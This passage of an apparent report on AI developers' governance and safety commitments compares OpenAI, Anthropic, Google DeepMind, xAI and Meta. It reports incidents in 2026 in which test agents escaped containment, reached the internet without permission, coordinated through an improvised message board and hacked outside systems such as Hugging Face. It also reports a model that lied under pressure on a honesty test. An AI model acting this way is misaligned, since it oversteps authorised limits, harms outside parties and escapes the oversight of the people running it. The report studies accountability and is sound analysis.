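| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
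| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software gains little from a model arriving a month early and could suffer if the model were unsafe. A director who owns part of a supplier gains more directly when OpenAI grows. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. ArcaMax reports that the campaign group EyesOnOpenAI called those holdings "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to Bonta's office. That is an allegation, and owning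 shares in a supplier can be proper if the owner discloses them and the board follows the right procedure.

The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. If "independent" only means not employed by OpenAI, the board easily meets this requirement, because Altman is the only employee on it.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. The restructuring gave it about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. If a delayed release lowered the company's value, the Foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work. Its directors are supposed to ignore this when they make safety decisions, but that would be easier if the Foundation's funds didn't depend on the company's value.

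The committee's lack of staff may matter more than any of this. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, to support its grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

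Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation leaves oversight to the company. Some of the company's employees may also help the committee without any announcement, but they would be checking the work of colleagues and managers on whom their careers depend. Toner once had to ask for proof of a safety approval herself, and there is little sign that a director in her position today would have an investigator to do it for her.

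On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and the committee. About six weeks before the deadline, he became the second Foundation director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, because the appointment followed the uproar over Hugging Face.

Christiano was a strange choice if the aim was reassuring publicity, although the timing is suspicious. He wrote in his statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, figures he called subjective. California later quoted his warning in a lawsuit against OpenAI, without naming him.

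Christiano's appointment gives the committee more expertise and one more member without a duty to the company's stockholders. It doesn't solve the staff shortage, and two directors out of eleven can't outvote the rest. Christiano has advised judging developers by what outsiders can verify, but outsiders can see very little of the committee's work.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing. The OpenAI case is useful here because the company published a fairly detailed account of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

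The first known warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related problem in July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. So by the end of June at least two groups of employees had seen signs that the agents were not working separately as intended. Neither group's information seems to have reached the people who most needed it.

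A week later, heavy activity by the agents caused an internal service to fail. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service. Not For Private Gain dates the restart of the cybersecurity evaluations to 7 July. OpenAI hasn't publicly said who approved the restart. The company has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules were not clear enough.

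The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI might have caught it in time with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used this monitoring on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little generous, because the company had improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Still, the failure was mainly one of management, because OpenAI already knew how to monitor its models but did not monitor tests in which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

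OpenAI didn't know until 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On 19 July an alert about a different part of the agents' activity led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

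OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the agents' later activity itself, and it disclosed its responsibility within a day of making the connection. But it made the connection only with Hugging Face's help. If the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done outside its systems.

### What did the committee know?

Almost nothing is known about the committee's role in these events. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents. It is also unclear whether the committee knew that some evaluations ran without monitoring, or whether it had any say in the restart.

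Either the committee knew about the warnings and made a serious mistake by letting the tests continue, or it was left uninformed, as were the directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. The second explanation seems more likely, because even the leaders handling the July problem didn't have all the information and couldn't have passed on what they didn't know. The chair has a right to receive whatever the company's directors receive, but that would not have helped if the directors had received nothing.

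Part-time directors could require monitoring of every test that uses reduced safeguards, and a report to the committee whenever agents escape their limits. Nobody could reasonably expect them to decide whether a particular test should stop, but the agreements give the committee oversight of safety "processes and practices", which would include both requirements. The committee's most prominent power, to halt a release, was irrelevant here because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack.

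The incident doesn't show that directors broke their duty to consider only the mission. *Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point, but on-call staff made the decision we know most about. The duty binds directors, so it has little effect on decisions that never reach them.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would oversee the company's review of the incident. A spokesperson repeated this in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Overseeing the review is an appropriate job for the committee, but the review covers events in which the committee itself may have failed.

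The outside investigation does little to fill this gap. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the sighting in May or the decision in June, so the independent account is much more useful for understanding how the agents behaved than how OpenAI's management did.

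### The pauses and the shelved model

After the attack, OpenAI delayed training it wanted to do. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it announced that this pause had lasted two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". During this period, OpenAI was also deciding how to handle Astra's Critical hacking ability.

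In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reports differ on the reason. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got around restrictions on internet access during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

At the end of that month, Reuters (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

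It is hard to say how much these decisions hurt OpenAI's business. The company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and hopes to go public in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it had strong reasons to keep releasing better models. Its revenue grew by about half from the previous quarter, but that doesn't show that the pauses did little harm, because a pause in training mostly affects products that would have appeared months later.

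OpenAI doesn't seem to have said when the September pause ended. In an essay published on 30 November, it described the pause in the past tense and said it had come "at a real competitive cost", as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. Its October release of a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, shows that product launches hadn't stopped, but not that training of its most capable models had fully resumed. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently remains unreleased.

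### Governance working late, or a reaction to exposure?

A supporter of the new structure can argue that it eventually worked. OpenAI had directors with a duty to put safety first, a committee that could stop releases and a framework with a Critical threshold. When the danger became clear, the company slowed down, devoted more computing power to monitoring and withheld a model. A dispute over trust nearly destroyed OpenAI in 2023, but in 2026 it paused its most valuable work twice without an open fight between managers and directors.

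A sceptic can answer that managers acted because of public scrutiny. By the time OpenAI announced the first pause, it had publicly admitted responsibility for the attack. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena on the company in late August and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company that had ignored its own warnings in May and June could hardly have carried on as before. On this account, the August pause would have happened even without the committee.

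The sceptic's explanation fits the August pause better. The company had reacted to the earlier warnings by patching its systems and continuing, and the main change by August was that outsiders knew. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the problem came up in internal tests and the public might not have learned about it before the release. But releasing a model that exceeds its authority would have been legally risky for a company already under investigation, so fear of the consequences could explain this decision too.

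Both explanations can be partly true, since directors find it easier to insist on a delay when the press and prosecutors are on their side. If the committee or a real sense of duty caused the restraint, it should continue when attention moves elsewhere, but if exposure caused it, OpenAI will probably be less careful about problems that outsiders cannot see. Records showing who first proposed each pause, and whether the committee required any of them, would help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published such records.

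### California's lawsuit and the missing report

Bonta has investigated OpenAI more forcefully than the quarterly meetings in the memorandum would suggest. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the Foundation that was supposed to oversee it.

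The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it isn't clear how serious most of those cases were. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, the Associated Press reported. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem since the Hugging Face hack (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

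Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies that never signed a memorandum, so the case is weak evidence that the restructuring agreements gave him new power. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's description is accurate, the regular meetings OpenAI promised him in 2025 had not given him the information he needed.

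The memorandum could still help him argue later that OpenAI knew what the state expected of it. But so far, the agreements have mostly produced formal changes, such as the appointment of a second Foundation-only director.

OpenAI's first annual report on the mission would be an obvious place to explain what the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident and whether it ordered the pauses. The restructuring was a year old in late October 2026, but no report appears to have been public by the end of November. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI might argue that it isn't late. An attorney general could presumably ask for the report at the next quarterly meeting.

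## Do developers without a boardroom crisis keep their promises better?

If weak governance leads to broken promises, developers with stronger overseers should break fewer of them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have never had a board dismiss the chief executive and take him back within a week, as OpenAI's did, but this doesn't show that their overseers are stronger. A company can also be calm because nobody in it is able to challenge the people in charge. A fair comparison with OpenAI therefore requires looking at who could overrule management at each company, and at what happened when keeping a promise conflicted with the company's commercial interests.

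### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic is the most promising candidate for strong governance because its founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside. All seven had worked there, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at his company, and he told them it couldn't. But a board that can't suddenly remove a chief executive may find it harder to stop him from doing something dangerous.

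Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted more than this because the legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They hold a single share, called Class T, which pays them nothing and which they can't sell.

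The trustees don't manage the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the rules it adopted for the listing make this harder.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and other shareholders elect three more. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in the shareholders' election through a company called Founder LLC. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. KSL's *Who controls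 powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder.

If the trustees became convinced that Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace their own three directors with people who would vote to remove him, but they would need a fourth vote. It would have to come from a director the founders elected or from the seventh director, whom a committee including Amodei's sister had approved. The seventh director might well side with the trustees, and the founders apparently could not easily remove that director alone. Still, Anthropic's statement that the trust elects a majority of the board is true only if one counts a director whom the founders can reject. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and "may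 not be able to remove a majority".

The founders are a partial check on one another. Each has one vote on how to use Founder LLC's share, and the majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei would therefore lose control if four of his six co-founders turned against him. Musk and Zuckerberg face a weaker check. But some of the seven founders have known each other for more than a decade, and they left OpenAI together, so they seem unlikely to disagree about safety when an outsider would most want a second opinion.

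### Can investors abolish the trust?

For years, critics worried more about investors than about the founders. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's designers wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" for the stockholders and said the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

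Because Anthropic hadn't published the details of its trust, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was somewhat more reassuring. It interprets the certificate to mean that the trust's special share exists until the trust gives it up, and that Anthropic can't take away the holder's powers while the share exists. But in June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that considered Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's but still found an investor "kill switch".

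These readings are hard to reconcile. They may differ because the charter protects the share while a separate agreement governs the trust that holds it. The listing may also have changed the answer. If Founder LLC's 50.1% counts in a vote on the trust, no group of investors can reach a supermajority without the founders. That would protect the trust against impatient shareholders but leave it dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to supervise.

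Very little is known about how the trustees have used their powers. They have elected directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. There is no public record of them removing a director or opposing a management decision. When Zachary Robinson left the trust, Anthropic published a statement in which he said its leaders' commitment to safety had impressed him. He had seen more than any outsider, but people who leave on good terms rarely criticise a company in its own announcement.

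The board also has a safety and risk committee, which Fan and Nguyen want the law to require of every AI start-up. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, and the committee does not appear to have said whether it has ever delayed a model. OpenAI's committee has its faults, but according to sworn testimony it asked for two delays. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Neither the trust nor the committee has yet faced anything like that in public.

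### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and that it would pause if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, called this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. She wrote for the Midas Project, which tracks and campaigns against breaches of such commitments, so she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

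The pledge was never quite absolute. Later versions of the policy said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic separated the measures it would take whatever others did from those it thought the whole industry should take, and moved the firm requirement to stop out of the first group. It says it would delay development if it believed both that it had a significant lead over its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

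Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its protection against theft of the model's weights isn't ready. The old policy required Anthropic to stop until the protection was in place. The new one has no such automatic pause. If a rival is only a month behind, Anthropic can continue and describe the remaining risk in a report, though other parts of the policy might still restrain it.

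Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a serious argument if one believes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because a pause would then leave the most powerful models to less careful developers. But every developer can make the same argument about itself, and Anthropic needed a policy on pausing only for situations where a pause would put it at a disadvantage.

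Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason: the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have required a ruinous slowdown, so staff had a strong incentive not to find it. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. If he is right about the incentive, though, a strict promise can undermine the tests meant to trigger it, and a looser one might lead to more honest testing.

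Karnofsky's argument works best when a company judges its own models. An outside tester who loses nothing from a pause would not feel the same pressure, so Anthropic could have kept the rule and had someone else make the judgement. That would have been difficult in February 2026, when few outsiders had enough access. Still, his observation supports independent testing at least as well as it supports a weaker promise.

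Some critics had expected the change. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not pay for billion-dollar training runs and then accept a promise that stood in the way of returns. Gallagher largely agrees with Kaplan about the cause, since she thinks the policy failed because it bound Anthropic alone. But she draws the opposite conclusion, that governments need to impose minimum standards on everybody.

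Gallagher also criticises Anthropic's response to SB 53, a new California law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had supported the law, but shortly before it took effect, the company wrote a separate, much thinner document to submit instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. She says this document describes levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore remained voluntary, because the law bound the company only to the vaguer document.

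Under the policy's procedure, Anthropic's board had to approve changes and consult the trust about them. The trustees had influence because they elect directors, but they had no veto. They have not publicly objected to version 3.0. They may well have agreed with it, since people without a financial stake can also believe that pausing alone would do more harm than good. Whether or not they agreed, the most elaborate oversight arrangement in the industry did not preserve the promise that seemed most in need of oversight.

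Anthropic didn't break its promise, since it changed the rule openly and there is no public evidence that it had already reached a point where the old version would have required it to stop. But outsiders who had relied on the pledge since 2023 lost it before they could see whether it worked.

### What Anthropic did when its models caused trouble

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to the Anadolu Agency, the models broke into three organisations during badly configured security tests, and the incidents went back to April. In one incident, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

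The delay of up to three months is uncomfortable for a company with Anthropic's reputation. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, although the company may already have been looking. A trust, a safety committee and seven founders who had warned about AI for years didn't prevent roughly the same type of failure as OpenAI's. The damage was apparently much smaller, with nothing like 700 agents attacking one target.

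Anthropic then halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused some training, which it described as its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Like OpenAI in August, Anthropic acted after the problem was public, so the pause doesn't show whether its overseers would have insisted on one in private. Anthropic has not said that the trust or the board ordered it.

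Two other decisions are better evidence of restraint. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If this is accurate, Anthropic made a large sacrifice, and the delay began in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted the time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had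 found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei considered the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas Infocom, summarising TechCrunch, linked OpenAI's September pause to a series of security incidents.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is far more sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also kept releasing commercial products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but this is weak evidence about what investors thought, because a major index provider was adding Anthropic that day and index funds had to buy.

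The same article contains the best reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. So securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety, gives outsiders better evidence for this delay than the trust does. La Nación's article quotes Gadinis making a similar point, that the questions a public company has to answer may be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's special structure.

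Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. An outsider would have difficulty catching a breach.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 was stricter than its written policy. In February it said it could no longer promise to slow down alone, but it then did so at least twice. This suggests that its present leaders have good intentions, and it fits the view that conviction can restrain a company without anyone forcing it. It is weak evidence that the governance structure works, because the decisions seem to have come from the chief executive, whom the structure was built to check. A later chief executive could stop making such decisions without breaking any rule.

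### Google DeepMind

DeepMind tried to get an independent overseer and failed. After Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, perhaps like a nonprofit's. They thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google combined the laboratory with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind, which now builds the models for Google's products.

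Google DeepMind's managers answer to Google's managers, who answer to the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Nobody in this chain has a special duty to put safety before profit. The arrangement is orderly and well staffed, and a sudden collapse is not a concern. If calm, professional management were enough to make a developer keep its safety commitments, Google should have a good record of keeping them.

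Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish the model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Millions of people could use the model in those three weeks. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was honouring those commitments.

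Google's commitments were worded less strictly than the accusation against it suggests. The companies at Seoul promised to be transparent about how they implemented their safety frameworks, but set no deadline for a report on each model. The White House commitments of 2023 did promise reports on all significant new public releases, and a label such as "experimental" doesn't obviously exempt a widely available model. Google seems to have kept that promise late, after critics complained. The delay matters because people who want to avoid a dangerous model need the information before they start using it.

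A more recent case is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". When the Midas Project asked for them, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further tests, and that these confirmed the model was safe to release.

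Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher thinks this means the new Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model. She may be right, but this is an inference, and Google may have tested the model thoroughly in private. The episode shows how hard it is to check even a fairly precise rule when the company decides what counts as a new model.

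Google was more open about dropping its promise on weapons. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract, the company published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security.

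Google may have had good reasons to drop the promise. Many people think that democratic governments need advanced weapons, and the international situation had changed since 2018. But keeping the promise would also have meant giving up valuable defence contracts that rivals were already competing for. Google could drop it without asking anyone outside Alphabet, and the employees whose protest had led to the promise had no formal say.

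### xAI

Elon Musk runs xAI, and nobody can overrule him. He founded the company in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had quietly dropped that status by May 2024. His rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought xAI and sold shares to the public in an offering that, according to The Straits Times, concentrated power with Musk. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk told the court that the profit motive made AI dangerous, then acknowledged that xAI is also run for profit, Axios reported.

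xAI's record is also the worst of the four. The signatories at Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in February 2025. That month, xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders and promised a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline too. It published a fuller framework in August, about six months late. xAI could easily have kept its original promise, since writing such a document takes few of a large AI company's resources.

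In July, xAI released Grok 4, then its most powerful model, without a report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for this. They worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release, whereas Google had taken three weeks.

In its new framework, xAI set an unusually clear rule that it would not release a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe when put under pressure. About a week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher replied that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act by itself, as programming models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking,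 scored 49%, just within the limit.

The limit was lenient, so a company that wanted to look responsible with little effort might have been expected to respect it. In xAI's defence, it voluntarily published the 71.9% figure, which allowed critics to object. But the publication had no consequences, and no independent director, trustee or committee is known to have asked why a week-old rule did not apply.

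Musk's attitude is hard to read. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court about the company's "safety card", a common term for a report on a model's tests, he smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?" Axios thought he was trolling. It also reported that Grok had produced racist messages, sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. These harms are more ordinary than those in most safety frameworks, and a company that struggles to prevent them gives little reason to trust that it can prevent rarer and more serious ones.

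### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and has about 60% of shareholders' votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He can therefore replace any director who resists him, and the other shareholders don't have enough votes to remove him. The Straits Times mentions one consequence, that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Pressure from outside the company's governance eventually led Meta to agree, in August 2026, to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the subject.

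Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model it rated critical-risk. It judged a model largely by whether it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a comparable model elsewhere could make Meta's own look less risky.

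In April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, it replaced this document with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version also covers the risk of people losing control of a model, so Meta added to its promises in this respect. As at Google and xAI, no outside body had to agree to the change.

In September 2026, shortly after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg suggested that a general slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. This is Meta's clearest claim to have sacrificed something for safety. If his account is accurate, a founder with nearly complete control chose caution without being forced to. But he was using the example to argue that companies could make such decisions by themselves, and outsiders can't tell how long the model would otherwise have taken or whether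 it was simply not ready to sell.

### Comparing the five companies

| Company | Who could overrule management | A promise that became costly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's directors, most of whom also direct the company | To prepare safeguards before a model reaches the Critical level | It reached the level first, then paused some work and released the model |
| Anthropic | The founders as a group, or the trust with one more vote | To pause if safeguards are inadequate | It removed the promise openly, then delayed models voluntarily |
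| Google DeepMind | Google's managers and Alphabet's board and founders | To report on each major model, and not to build weapons | It reported three weeks late, and removed the weapons promise openly |
| xAI | Nobody except Musk | To publish a framework and withhold models that lie too often | It published six months late and released a model over the limit |
| Meta | Nobody except Zuckerberg | To withhold a model until its risk is acceptable | Zuckerberg says Meta delayed one, which outsiders can't check |

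The results partly support the theory that weak governance makes safety commitments less reliable. xAI concentrates power in one person and has the most obvious breaches, while Anthropic has the most elaborate oversight and has probably given up the most for safety. The other companies make the pattern less clear.

Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic make the link between weak governance and broken commitments much less clear. Zuckerberg has about as much power over Meta as Musk has over xAI, yet Meta's public record contains nothing as blatant as xAI releasing a model that exceeded a limit it had set a week earlier. OpenAI has a committee with the formal power to stop a release, and Google DeepMind does not, but OpenAI's record isn't obviously better. Anthropic's restraint seems to come from its founders, whose views about AI would probably have made them cautious under an ordinary board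 too.

Several other differences could explain the results just as well. xAI started years after its rivals and had more to gain from skipping safety steps. Companies that promise less also have fewer promises to break. Because no competitor had made such a firm pledge to pause, Anthropic drew criticism when its own ended. Disclosure distorts the comparison too, because Anthropic looks worse for reporting its models' break-ins than a developer that never searched its records would.

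Five companies with one or two known cases each are too few to separate these explanations, and none of them clearly has strong governance. To estimate how much good oversight helps, one would want at least one developer whose overseers had stopped a determined chief executive and made the decision last. OpenAI's directors tried something similar in 2023 and failed. Nobody is known to have tried at the other four, so the comparison is between companies with weak checks and companies with untested ones.

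The absence of a boardroom crisis is a bad reason to believe a developer's promises. Each of the four companies without one has missed, weakened or reinterpreted at least one promise, or can offer only its own word that it kept it. OpenAI also may not be a uniquely bad case. Its failures are better documented, partly because its directors fought in public and then testified under oath in a lawsuit.

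### When a company revises a promise properly

When Anthropic removed its pledge to pause and Google removed its weapons pledge, both companies announced the change and gave reasons. Employees who objected could resign, customers could go elsewhere, and legislators learned that they could no longer count on those promises. None of this is possible when a company secretly breaks a rule, for example by skipping a safety test, so an observer is right to trust a company that revises its commitments openly more than one that conceals a breach.

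However, the people the promise was meant to protect may be no safer. If thieves steal a dangerous model because Anthropic continued training before its security was ready, the board's proper approval of version 3.0 doesn't help the victims. A proper revision can even leave them with less recourse, because a company that changes its policy first has followed its rules and is harder to accuse of deception than one that breaks them secretly.

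Good internal governance makes this kind of revision easier, since a board that works well can approve a new policy quickly. Whether governance protects anyone depends on who has to agree to the change. OpenAI can't end its memorandum with California's attorney general unless he agrees. Anthropic had to consult its trustees about the pledge to pause but did not need their consent. If it had, at least one group with no shares in the company would have had to decide that the promise was no longer worth keeping.

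## What do systematic studies of company promises show?

Famous cases, such as Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause, are a biased sample of what developers have promised. Researchers avoided that bias for the 2023 White House commitments by checking every signatory against the same list. Other groups grade companies or track their policies. Older studies of the chemical and nuclear industries help show when voluntary safety programmes work.

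### Scoring the White House commitments

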